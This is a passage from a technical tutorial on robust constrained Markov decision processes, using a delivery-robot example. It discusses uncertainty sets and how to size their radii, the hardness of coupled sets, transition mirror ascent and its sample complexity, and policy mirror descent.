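Most designers let $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contain every distribution within some distance of the nominal one. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) uses the total variation, chi-squared and KL (Kullback–Leibler) versions. In the table, $\hat p$ is the nominal next-state distribution for one state and action, and $p$ is a distribution the adversary may choose. The last column gives the radius at which the robot's worst-case probability of a hit when driving fast reaches 0.2.

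| Set | Distributions allowed | What it represents | Radius for hits of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | $p=(1-\beta)\hat p+\beta q$, for any $q$ | An occasional complete failure of the model, after which anything can happen | $\beta=0.111$ |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\lvert p(s')-\hat p(s')\rvert\le\rho$ | Probability moving between any two outcomes, seen before or not | $\rho=0.1$ |
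| Chi-squared | $\sum_{s'}\frac{(p(s')-\hat p(s'))^2}{\hat p(s')}\le\rho$ | Errors in the frequencies of known outcomes, with tight limits on rare ones | $\rho=0.111$ |
| KL | $\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}\le\rho$ | Known outcomes becoming more or less likely by some factor | $\rho=0.044$ |
| Wasserstein | $\min_{\kappa}\mathbb{E}_{\kappa}[d(X,Y)]\le\rho$ | Outcomes landing a little away from where the model puts them | Depends on the distances $d$ |

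Readers can't interpret a radius without knowing the type of uncertainty set. The $\ell_1$ distance, which Bossens and Nitanda describe as arguably the most widely used, is twice the total variation distance, so the same set may have a radius of 0.1 in one paper and 0.2 in another.

The choice of set matters most for outcomes that the nominal model rules out. In that model the robot never hits anything when it drives slowly. The chi-squared and KL formulas divide by $\hat p$, so giving a hit any probability would make the distance infinite, and no finite radius allows it. A total variation or contamination set does allow it. If "slow" had the same total variation radius of 0.1 as "fast", worst-case hits would be $0.1+0.1x$, and the largest safe $x$ would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. With a KL set, the worst-case hit rate for slow driving would stay at zero, even though a hundred slow runs without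 a hit are compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. A KL set is therefore unsuitable when the simulator cannot produce the accident in question.

In the Wasserstein formula, $X$ follows $\hat p$, $Y$ follows $p$, and $\kappa$ is a joint distribution of the two, which acts as a plan for moving probability from one place to another. The distance is the smallest possible average length of the move. Suppose the robot's stopping point is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and worn brakes shift it 5 cm further. The Wasserstein distance is then 5 cm. The total variation distance is 0.20, but a total variation set of that size also contains kernels in which the robot ends up anywhere in the building on a fifth of its runs.

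Designers can also apply the Wasserstein distance to whole kernels. If they have several estimates of the kernel, say one from each building, they can let nature draw a new kernel at each step from some distribution close to those estimates. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that, if the choices are separate for each state and the resulting set is convex and closed, this model is equivalent to an RMDP whose uncertainty set contains the average kernels.

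### Setting the radius from data

A standard way to choose a total variation radius starts from the fact that this distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. By Hoeffding's inequality, after $n$ independent runs, the chance that an event's true probability exceeds its observed frequency by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. With $k$ possible outcomes there are $2^k-2$ events to worry about, leaving out "nothing happens" and "something happens". Adding up their chances gives

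$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p)\ge t\big)\le(2^k-2)\,e^{-2nt^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big((2^k-2)/\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

is large enough with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The robot has three outcomes, so with 100 fast runs and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is $\sqrt{\ln(120)/200}=0.155$. The next table assumes that the observed frequencies match the nominal model and that "slow" is known exactly.

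| Fast runs | Radius | Worst-case hits when driving fast | Largest safe $x$ | Worst-case lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.155 | 0.255 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 240 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.049 | 0.149 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.115 | 1 | 0.12 |

The radius of 0.1 used for the robot corresponds to about 240 test runs. The bound is loose because it holds for any distribution and for all six events at once. After 100 runs, the standard error of the hit rate is 0.03, a fifth of the radius. A designer who only needs an upper limit on hits can apply Hoeffding's inequality to that one event, which reduces the radius after 100 runs from 0.155 to 0.122. Larger problems need more runs because they have many state-action pairs, and all their bounds must hold together. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of pairs guarantees this. With 100 pairs of three outcomes each, a radius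 of 0.1 takes 470 runs per pair, or 47,000 in total.

The robust guarantee holds as long as the true kernel is in the set. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) therefore construct a confidence region for the kernel from observations and find a policy that does at least as well as its worst-case performance over that region, with confidence of at least $1-\beta$. The true confidence may be higher, because the policy can still do this well when the true kernel lies outside the region.

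If the radius is too small, this guarantee no longer holds, and more data may not help. With ten thousand simulator runs, the radius is 0.015 and the robot always drives fast. If the real hit rate is 0.15, the robot breaks its limit of 0.12. The extra runs made the estimate of the simulator more accurate, but they did not make the simulator more like the real building. To cover that difference, the radius has to be based on runs of the real robot or on engineers' judgement about things like floor friction and brake wear.

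If the radius is too large, the policy gives up performance needlessly, and there may be no feasible policy. Suppose the engineers also test "slow" 100 times and give it a radius of 0.155. Every policy then has worst-case hits of at least 0.155, and the problem has no solution. Bossens and Nitanda recommend tighter sets, as long as they still contain the true environment.

### Sets that couple the states

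An uncertainty set that lets the crew be in only one corridor would avoid the excessive caution, but it would not be rectangular. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, a result that Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, credit to Wiesemann and colleagues.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a short proof that computing the worst case can be NP-hard when the adversary's choices are coupled across states. In the proof, one-way roads join $n$ places. The agent has no choices and earns 1 each time it is at its starting place. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each place must sum to 1, and so must those of the roads into it. This second condition couples the states and ensures that the average time between visits to the start is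 at most $n$ steps and that the agent's return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The adversary can push the return down to that value only if some tour visits every place exactly once and comes back. Computing the worst case would therefore show whether such a tour exists, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem.

One proposal is to couple the states through shared factors, in what researchers call an r-rectangular set:

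$$p(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s'),\qquad w_i\in\mathcal{W}_i.$$

The weights $u_i$ are known, and the adversary chooses the factors $w_i$, each of which affects every state that gives it weight. Dynamic programming still works if the costs depend only on the current state and action. A factor then matters only through the average future cost it leads to, so the worst choice for one state is also the worst for every other state.

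For the same reason, the coupling achieves little. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that when costs may also depend on the next state, only s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are compatible with dynamic programming. When costs don't depend on the next state, some coupled sets are also compatible, but each has an equivalent rectangular set that gives every policy the same worst-case value. A designer who adopts factors to avoid excessive caution, and then solves the problem by dynamic programming, therefore still gets the overly cautious solution.

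If costs do depend on the next state, even a single factor makes the worst case NP-hard to compute, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The designer can sometimes avoid this by changing when the cost is counted. The cost of a hit is the same wherever the robot came from, so the designer can count it one step later, in the state that follows the hit, and adjust for the discount.

Another approach limits how often the adversary may act. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the kernel can depart from the nominal one at most $k$ times in a run. If the nominal model has no crew and $k=1$, worst-case hits in the two corridors are 0.2 instead of 0.4. Adding the number of departures so far to the state makes the problem (s,a)-rectangular again, but requires $k+1$ copies of every state. The best policy then depends on the number of past departures, which the robot may not know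 because it sees where it ended up but not the transition probabilities.

A third kind of set puts one limit on the total change over all states and actions. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats such a set as a union of (s,a)-rectangular sets. Each way of dividing the total among the state-action pairs gives one rectangular set, whose worst case is easy to find, but searching over the divisions is hard.

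The best policy may be hard to find even when the worst case is easy to find. If the set is a short list of kernels, a planner can find a policy's worst case by evaluating it under each kernel, but Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal policy for such a list is NP-hard. They also give an example with three states and two kernels in which always taking one action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, while always taking the other has a worst-case cost of only 0.1. Any small change to the first policy makes it worse, so gradient descent that starts there stays near it. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* claims global optimality for gradient-based methods on coupled sets, which requires assumptions that exclude this example.

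### Fixed and changing environments

The same uncertainty set can describe an environment that is unknown but fixed, or one that changes at every step. The worst case is the same for both if the set is rectangular and the policy has no memory. This is because the adversary is then solving an MDP, which has an optimal solution that makes the same choice on every visit to a state.

The difference can be large for coupled sets. In the corridor example, a crew that stays put causes 0.2 expected hits, while one that moves ahead of the robot causes 0.4. The rectangular set is therefore not too cautious if the crew does move around.

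Memory also matters, because a policy with memory can learn about a fixed environment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions at every second step. One action always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy without memory picks at random every time and has a value of 2.37. A policy that picks at random once and remembers the result has a value of 4.29. If the adversary can swap the actions at every visit, memory doesn't help and the best value is 2.37 again. Memory also doesn't help if the set includes a kernel in which each action succeeds half the time, because the agent then learns nothing from the results.

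Without constraints, and with a convex rectangular set, the designer can therefore ignore both memory and the distinction between fixed and changing environments. With constraints, Ganguly and Ghosh prove that the best policy for an RCMDP may need memory even when the set is rectangular, because the right action near the end can depend on how much of the constrained quantity has already built up. Safety against a changing environment implies safety in every fixed one, but they also construct a policy that just meets its constraint in every fixed environment in the set and violates it when the environment can react to what has happened so far. Anyone who claims that a policy with memory is robustly safe should therefore specify the kind of adversary.

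### Continuous states

When states are continuous, the probabilities can't be listed in a table, so the designer writes the kernel as a formula with a few parameters and lets the adversary vary those. The parameters can be physical, like the pole lengths in Mankowitz and colleagues' balancing task, or belong to a general-purpose family of distributions. Bossens and Nitanda mention two such families, both from earlier work on RMDPs.

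A Gaussian mixture kernel has the form

$$p_\xi(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\omega_m\,\mathcal{N}\big(s';\,\mu_m(s,a),\,\Sigma_m\big),$$

where the adversary's parameters $\xi$ may include the weights $\omega_m$ and the means $\mu_m$, each within a set distance of its nominal value. One component might describe a dry floor and another a wet one. Changing a weight makes wet floors more common, and changing a mean makes the robot slide further. Suppose again that the stopping point has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and that a wall stands 20 cm beyond the mean. The robot hits the wall on 2.3% of runs. Moving the mean by 5 cm raises this to 6.7%, so a small change in a parameter can nearly triple a constraint cost.

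An entropy kernel reweights the nominal one:

$$p_\theta(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(s')/\tau\big)}{\sum_{u}\hat p(u\mid s,a)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(u)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\phi(s')$ is a list of features of the next state and the sum becomes an integral when states are continuous. The form comes from the KL set, whose worst-case distribution multiplies each nominal probability by an exponential function of the future cost. The entropy kernel replaces that future cost, which is hard to compute, with a weighted sum of features. If the only feature is whether the robot hit something, multiplying the weight of a hit by 2.25 turns the nominal probabilities for "fast", (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), into (0.711, 0.089, 0.2). Like the KL set, this kernel can never produce an outcome that the nominal model rules out.

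A single $\theta$ applies to every state, so these sets are generally coupled across states, and the guarantees for rectangular sets do not carry over automatically. Bossens and Nitanda's main theorem for values estimated from simulated runs uses sets that limit the transition probabilities directly, so it doesn't cover these parametric kernels.

### Uncertain costs

Uncertain costs are easier to handle than uncertain transitions. For a known kernel, a policy's value is $\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, where $d$ is the policy's occupancy measure. This is linear in the costs, so the adversary's problem is straightforward for any convex set of costs described by simple inequalities, whether or not the set is rectangular. If there is a finite list of possible cost functions, finding the best policy is a linear program.

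The simplest case is an error of up to $\epsilon$ in the cost of each state and action, independently. The adversary raises every cost by $\epsilon$, which adds $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy under every kernel. In the objective, this raises the reported worst case but doesn't change how policies rank. In a constraint, it has the same effect as lowering the limit from $b_j$ to $b_j-\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.001 per step lowers a limit of 0.12 to 0.02. If the possible error $\epsilon(s,a)$ differs between actions, the planner adds it to the cost and solves the problem as before. The policy will then tend to avoid actions whose costs are poorly known.

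The effect is different when the adversary has to divide a limited error among the actions in a state. If the errors $\delta(s,a)$ must satisfy $\sum_a\delta(s,a)^2\le\alpha^2$, the adversary concentrates them on the actions the policy takes most, and each visit to $s$ costs an extra

$$\alpha\sqrt{\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)^2}.$$

This is $\alpha$ for a deterministic policy and $0.71\,\alpha$ for an even mixture of two actions. This kind of cost adversary is therefore equivalent to regularising the policy with a penalty that favours mixing. Another set of allowed errors gives a more familiar penalty. If the errors must satisfy $\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\delta(s,a)/\tau}\le 1$ for some reference policy $\pi_0$, the extra cost per visit is exactly $\tau$ times the KL divergence $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$. Mirror descent uses the same divergence to limit its steps,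 but there $\pi_0$ is the previous policy, so the penalty disappears as the policy converges. With a fixed $\pi_0$, the penalty remains and continues to protect against errors in the costs.

If a single limit $\alpha$ covers the errors in all states together, the extra cost is $\alpha\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)^2}$, which penalises a policy for returning to the same few states and actions. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues show more generally that, when the kernel is known, minimising the worst case over a set of costs is equivalent to minimising a convex function of the occupancy measure.

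When a constraint cost is uncertain, the regularisation term belongs inside the constraint. If the kernel is known, the problem remains convex in the occupancy measure, so there is no duality gap under Slater's condition. But the policy may now have to randomise its actions to satisfy the constraint, and a feasible policy may not exist. Regularising only the objective, for instance with a bonus for randomness, gives no guarantee against errors in a constraint cost.

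These conveniences can disappear when the transitions are uncertain too. If costs depend on the next state, the adversary chooses both the costs and the probabilities that multiply them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard, even for s-rectangular sets. Costs that depend only on the current state and action avoid this particular difficulty.

Having several constraints brings back the coupling in another way. Suppose they all have the same limit. A feasible policy must keep its largest worst-case constraint cost under that limit, as if the adversary chose which constraint cost applies. The adversary makes this choice once for the whole process, so the choice is not rectangular even if the transitions are. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues use this link between constraints and uncertain costs to prove that deciding whether an RCMDP has any feasible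 policy is NP-hard, even with (s,a)-rectangular transitions.

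## Computing the worst-case environment

Whenever the policy or the multipliers change, the adversary needs a new worst kernel. While both stay fixed, the adversary only has to maximise the value of the weighted cost $c_\lambda(s,a)=c_0(s,a)+\sum_j\lambda_jc_j(s,a)$. For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the earlier equation for the worst-case values, known as the robust Bellman equation, becomes

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c_\lambda(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big].$$

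*Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) credits this equation to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui. Repeated updates solve it, which leaves only the inner maximum for each state and action to explain.

### Sorting the next states

The inner maximum is easy to compute for an $\ell_1$ set. A radius of $r$ lets the adversary move $r/2$ of probability, and each unit moved raises the expected cost by the difference in value between the state that gains it and the state that loses it. The adversary should therefore move probability from the lowest-value next state to the highest-value one, going on to the next lowest whenever one runs out. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) sets out this procedure. Sorting the states is the slowest step, and *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) concludes that the robust update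 is almost as fast as the ordinary one.

Suppose the delivery robot now works all day, and at every step it is in a clear corridor, a queue or a crowd. A step in a queue adds 1 to lateness, and a step in a crowd adds 1 to the constraint cost, crowding. The multiplier is 2, so a step in a crowd adds 2 to the total cost. The policy is fixed, $\gamma=0.9$, and each next-state distribution has an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.2, so the adversary can move up to 0.1 of the probability between next states. The table lists probabilities in the order clear, queue, crowd.

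| Current state | Nominal probabilities | Worst-case probabilities | Nominal value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.66 | 6.02 |
| Queue | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 4.14 | 7.48 |
| Crowd | 0.05, 0.55, 0.4 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.52 | 9.76 |

From a crowd, the probability of moving to "clear" is only 0.05, so the adversary takes the other 0.05 from "queue". If every value starts at zero, 66 rounds of updates are enough to bring them all within 0.01 of the worst case. The cost from a clear corridor more than doubles because the adversary makes these small changes in probability at every step.

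In an s-rectangular set, the actions in a state may share one budget. The same rule then works for a fixed policy if the planner first multiplies each gain by $\pi(a\mid s)$, because moving probability under a rarely used action has little effect.

### One value function at a time

The sorting depends on the values, which differ for each cost. A crowd is the worst place for the weighted sum above, but for lateness alone a queue is worse, so the adversary sends the robot to queues instead. The next table gives the results from a clear corridor.

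| Kernel | Lateness | Crowding | Lateness + 2 × crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 2.08 | 0.29 | 2.66 |
| Worst for lateness | 3.11 | 0.41 | 3.93 |
| Worst for crowding | 2.50 | 1.76 | 6.02 |

The kernel that is worst for crowding is also worst for the weighted sum at any multiplier above about 0.45. Below that, the adversary switches to the kernel that is worst for lateness, and measured crowding falls from 1.76 to 0.41 even though the policy does not change.

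With $m$ constraints, a planner therefore has to solve the equation $m+1$ times, once for each cost, to find every separate worst case for a fixed policy.

### Transition mirror ascent

Robust Bellman updates require listing all states and finding the inner maximum quickly. Transition mirror ascent (TMA) instead improves the adversary's kernel with gradient steps. These steps also work with sampled estimates and with kernels that have a few parameters. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

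The gradient depends on the action-next-state value

$$G_p(s,a,s')=c(s,a,s')+\gamma V_p(s'),$$

which is the expected discounted cost from the moment the decision-maker takes action $a$ in state $s$, given that the next state is $s'$. Raising the probability of that transition changes the total cost at the rate

$$\frac{\partial V_p}{\partial p(s'\mid s,a)}=d_p(s,a)\,G_p(s,a,s'),$$

where $d_p$ is the policy's occupancy measure under $p$. A transition therefore matters more if the robot often reaches the state and takes the action, and if what follows is expensive.

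In each step, the adversary solves

$$p_{t+1}(\cdot\mid s,a)=\arg\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\Big\{\beta_t\sum_{s'}p(s')\,G_{p_t}(s,a,s')-B\big(p,p_t(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the step size and $B$ is a Bregman divergence, a type of distance measure that includes the KL divergence and half the squared Euclidean distance. The occupancy measure cancels because Wang and colleagues also weight the distance by it, so the adversary can update each state-action pair separately.

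With the KL divergence, the step multiplies each probability by $e^{\beta_tG}$ and rescales, provided the result stays inside the set. For the robot in a queue, a first step of size 0.2 changes the nominal probabilities from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to about (0.50, 0.33, 0.17), an $\ell_1$ distance of 0.193, which is just inside the radius. Later steps move the extra 0.03 from "queue" to "crowd". With the Euclidean distance, the adversary adds $\beta_tG$ to the probabilities and projects the result back onto the set.

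An exact step can never help the agent. The adversary could have kept $p_t$, at distance zero, so its new choice must satisfy $\sum_{s'}(p_{t+1}-p_t)\,G_{p_t}\ge 0$ for every state and action. The change in total cost is a weighted sum of these quantities:

$$V_{p_{t+1}}-V_{p_t}=\sum_{s,a}d_{p_{t+1}}(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big(p_{t+1}(s'\mid s,a)-p_t(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,G_{p_t}(s,a,s').$$

The weights are the new kernel's occupancy measure, which is never negative, so the cost cannot fall. This argument requires rectangularity because, in a coupled set, the adversary's gain in one state might require a loss in another, and the new weights could make the loss outweigh the gain.

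Bossens and Nitanda apply TMA to the weighted cost $c_\lambda$ and call the result Lagrangian TMA. The same argument applies to it.

### Convergence with exact values

Wang and colleagues prove two rates for costs between 0 and 1. Both depend on a mismatch coefficient $M$, the largest possible ratio between the share of discounted time spent in a state and the probability of starting there. With a fixed step size $\beta$, the shortfall from the worst case after $t$ steps is at most

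$$\frac1t\left(\frac{M}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{B(p^*,p_0)}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right),$$

where $p^*$ is the worst kernel and $B(p^*,p_0)$ is its distance from the starting kernel, weighted by occupancy. If each step is larger than the last by a factor of at least $1/\big(1-\frac{1-\gamma}{M}\big)$, the bound instead shrinks geometrically, in proportion to $\big(1-\frac{1-\gamma}{M}\big)^t$.

For a problem with three states, a uniform starting distribution and $\gamma=0.9$, $M$ is at most 3. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 takes up to 4,000 steps of fixed size, but only about 140 steps of growing size if the first is large. If the robot always starts in a clear corridor, $M$ is infinite and neither bound applies directly. But the updates don't depend on the starting distribution, so the designer can use the bound for a uniform start. The shortfall from any one state is then at most three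 times the average shortfall.

The step size $\beta_t$ has no upper limit. As it goes to infinity, the distance term drops out, and the adversary chooses the worst distribution for the current values, as in the sorting procedure. In the example, one such step takes the nominal kernel to the worst one. Small steps therefore have no advantage when the designer can list the states and compute exact values. They may still help the agent learn, as the gradual adversary seemed to do in Bossens's first navigation task.

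The choice of distance matters if the nominal model gives some outcome zero probability. The KL step multiplies probabilities, so a zero stays zero, even when the uncertainty set is an $\ell_1$ set that allows the outcome. In the example, the nominal model never takes the robot straight from a clear corridor into a crowd. A KL adversary that starts from the nominal model can only send the robot to queues, and its cost levels off at 4.75, below the true worst case of 6.02. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because $B(p^*,p_0)$ is infinite and the bound is therefore vacuous. Using the Euclidean distance avoids the problem, as does starting from a kernel in the set that gives every permitted outcome some probability. The same problem can arise when the adversary starts from the previous round's kernel, in which some probabilities may have shrunk almost to zero.

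### Estimating values from simulated runs

Approximate TMA, from Bossens and Nitanda, replaces $G$ with an average over simulated trajectories. For every combination of state, action and next state, the simulator starts with that transition and follows the policy and the current kernel for $H$ steps. The algorithm sums the discounted costs in each run, averages the sums over $N$ runs and uses the result to take a mirror ascent step.

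One line of the published pseudocode maximises over all probability distributions when it should maximise over $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. With growing steps, implementing this line as printed would eventually send the robot to the worst next state with probability close to 1, however small the uncertainty set.

If every estimate of $G$ is within $\epsilon_G$ of the truth, a step can help the agent, but only by up to $2\epsilon_G/(1-\gamma)$. For costs between $-C$ and $C$ and steps that grow by a factor of $1/\gamma$, the shortfall after $t$ steps is at most

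$$\left(1-\frac1K\right)^t\frac{3C}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4K}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_G.$$

The first term shrinks as the adversary takes more steps, but only better estimates can reduce the second. Bossens and Nitanda write $M$ where this formula has $K$, but their proof requires a different number. $K$ must be at least as large as both $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the largest ratio between a state's share of time under the worst kernel and its share under any other kernel in the set. Wang and colleagues' coefficient, divided by $1-\gamma$, always meets both conditions. With $\gamma=0.99$, $K$ is at least 100 and the second term is at least $40{,}000\,\epsilon_G$.

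Bossens and Nitanda state that a shortfall of at most $\epsilon$ requires

$$\tilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(\frac{S^2A\,M^3}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}\right)$$

samples, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithms. The power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is too low for the sample sizes in their own lemma, which are

$$H=\log_{1/\gamma}\frac{16KC}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon},\qquad N=\frac{2\gamma^{-2H}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2S^2A\,t}{\delta},$$

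where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. Substituting $H$ gives $\gamma^{-2H}=256K^2C^2/\big((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2\big)$, so $N$ grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$. The length $H$ contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the number of adversary steps contributes a factor of $K$. The total is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(\frac{S^2A\,K^3C^2}{(1-\gamma)^7\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The published proof drops the $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator of $N$ during the substitution, and also loses $C^2$ and the factor from $H$.

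Part of this can be recovered because $N$ is larger than necessary. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality with a permitted sampling error of $C\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. The range of a run's total cost also contains the factor $C/(1-\gamma)$, so these factors cancel and $N=2\gamma^{-2H}\log(2S^2At/\delta)$ is enough. This lowers the power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from 7 to 5. But $K$ is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the full dependence is still at least the eighth power. Moving from $\gamma=0.9$ to $0.99$ multiplies the bound by at least $10^8$, whereas the published formula with a constant $M$ gives a factor of $10^4$. The dependence on $\epsilon$ is correct. Bossens and Nitanda use it to show that their full algorithm needs about $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples, and this result is unaffected because it treats $\gamma$ as a constant.

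The missing $C^2$ matters because $C$ grows with the multipliers. If costs lie between $-1$ and 1, then $C=1+\sum_j\lambda_j$. With a single multiplier, raising it from 1 to 500 increases $C$ from 2 to 501, so the same absolute accuracy requires more than 60,000 times as many samples.

These formulas are impractical for choosing how many runs to schedule. For the three-state example, with a shortfall of 0.1, a 5% chance of failure, the smaller $N$ and the smallest possible $K$, they require more than $10^{17}$ simulated steps. Someone who has the kernel in a table can solve the same problem by hand. Bossens and Nitanda report results from one experiment after 40,000 and 400,000 steps, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the adversaries in experiments of this length.

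Designers who know the costs can avoid some of this work by estimating $V(s')$ for each of the $S$ states and calculating $G$ from those estimates, instead of estimating $G$ separately for $S^2A$ combinations. If the states fit in a table, they can compute $V$ exactly by solving a system of linear equations. For larger problems, the algorithm can fit a function to the simulated costs, but the theorem then applies only if the fitted function is accurate to within $\epsilon_G$ everywhere.

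### What the simulator must be able to do

TMA needs a simulator whose transitions the designer can set, because each step evaluates the policy under a kernel that the adversary has just changed. The sampling scheme above also requires starting runs from any chosen transition. Neither is possible with a real robot or a fixed log of past runs.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2020) points out that sampling from every kernel in an uncertainty set is infeasible. TMA doesn't require this, since it samples only from the kernels it reaches while searching for the worst one. A designer who has data only from the nominal environment can still estimate the nominal probabilities and apply the robust Bellman equation to them, because the sorting procedure needs only those probabilities.

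In a physics simulator, the designer can usually change only parameters such as friction or mass. For a kernel $p_\xi$ with parameters $\xi$, Wang and colleagues derive the gradient

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\xi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\log p_\xi(s'\mid s,a)}{\partial\xi}\,G(s,a,s')\right],$$

where the expectation is over transitions that the policy meets under $p_\xi$, with later ones counting for less. Ordinary runs under the current parameters are enough to estimate it. If the robot's stopping point is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the derivative with respect to $\mu$ is $(s'-\mu)/\sigma^2$. When overshooting tends to cost more than stopping short, the estimate is positive and the adversary moves the mean forward.

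This formula requires the derivative of the log-probability, which many physics simulators don't provide. If the simulator doesn't, the designer can run it at two nearby settings with the same random numbers and compare the costs. In both cases the set is usually coupled, so the adversary may stop at a kernel that is only locally the worst. Bossens and Nitanda's practical version takes gradient steps and clips each parameter to its permitted range.

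The algorithm must also set how long to run the adversary's optimisation before each policy update. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) solves the adversary's problem to a set precision before every policy update, and warns that alternating single steps is faster but prone to instability and oscillation. In Wang and colleagues' later method, the permitted shortfall can start large, but at each policy update it must be at most $\gamma$ times the previous one, so the shortfalls add up to no more than the first one divided by $1-\gamma$.

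### Detecting an adversary that has stopped short

Every kernel in the set gives a cost no higher than the worst case. An adversary that stops early therefore makes the policy look safer than it is, and a constraint may appear to hold when it doesn't. The KL adversary stuck at 4.75 shows that a kernel can stop changing without reaching the worst case.

If the designer can list the states, the robust Bellman equation provides a reliable test. Let $T$ stand for its right-hand side. Then for any estimate $U$ of the values, however poor,

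$$V^*(s)\le U(s)+\frac{\max_{u}\big[(TU)(u)-U(u)\big]}{1-\gamma},$$

where $V^*$ is the true worst-case value and the maximum is over all states. For the stuck adversary, one more update raises the value of a clear corridor by 0.22 and leaves the other two unchanged. The true worst case can therefore exceed 4.75 by at most 2.2, and in fact it exceeds it by 1.27. If the update changes nothing, the adversary has found the worst case. Applied to a constraint cost alone, the same formula gives an upper limit on the worst-case constraint cost, which is the number a safety claim needs.

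When there are too many states to list, tests can show that the adversary has missed the worst kernel but cannot confirm that it has found it. The designer can restart the adversary from several different kernels, evaluate the policy at the extreme settings of each parameter, and try combinations of settings that engineers consider dangerous. If any of these gives a higher cost than the adversary's kernel, the adversary has not found the worst one.

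The final evaluation should use fresh runs, because the runs that guided the search tend to overstate the cost of the chosen kernel. An adversary that picks the kernel with the highest estimated cost is likely to pick one whose estimate is too high. The search can then appear to have found the worst case when other kernels have a higher true cost.

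## Updating the policy and the multipliers by mirror descent

Once the adversary has chosen a kernel and the multipliers are fixed, finding a better policy is an ordinary MDP problem with the weighted cost $c_\lambda$. Solving it completely in each round makes the policy jump between extremes. The delivery robot would switch from always driving fast to never driving fast as the multiplier rose from 1.4 to 1.6, but the policy it needs, $x=0.6$, lies in between. Mirror descent moves the policy only part of the way toward that solution in each round.

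### Following the gradient without going far

The cost-to-go $Q_t(s,a)$ is the expected discounted weighted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy $\pi_t$ from then on. If $d_t(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$, raising the probability of an action changes the total cost at the rate

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\pi(a\mid s)}=d_t(s)\,Q_t(s,a).$$

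This rate is accurate only near the current policy, because a different policy visits different states and has different costs-to-go. Mirror descent therefore follows the gradient but adds a charge for distance:

$$\pi_{t+1}(\cdot\mid s)=\arg\min_{\pi}\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q_t(s,a)+\frac1\eta B\big(\pi,\pi_t(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The factor $d_t(s)$ cancels, as it does in transition mirror ascent, because the distance in each state is also weighted by $d_t(s)$.

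$B$ is a Bregman divergence. Any convex, differentiable function $h$ generates one:

$$B(x,y)=h(x)-\ell_y(x),\qquad\text{where}\qquad \ell_y(z)=h(y)+\nabla h(y)^\top(z-y).$$

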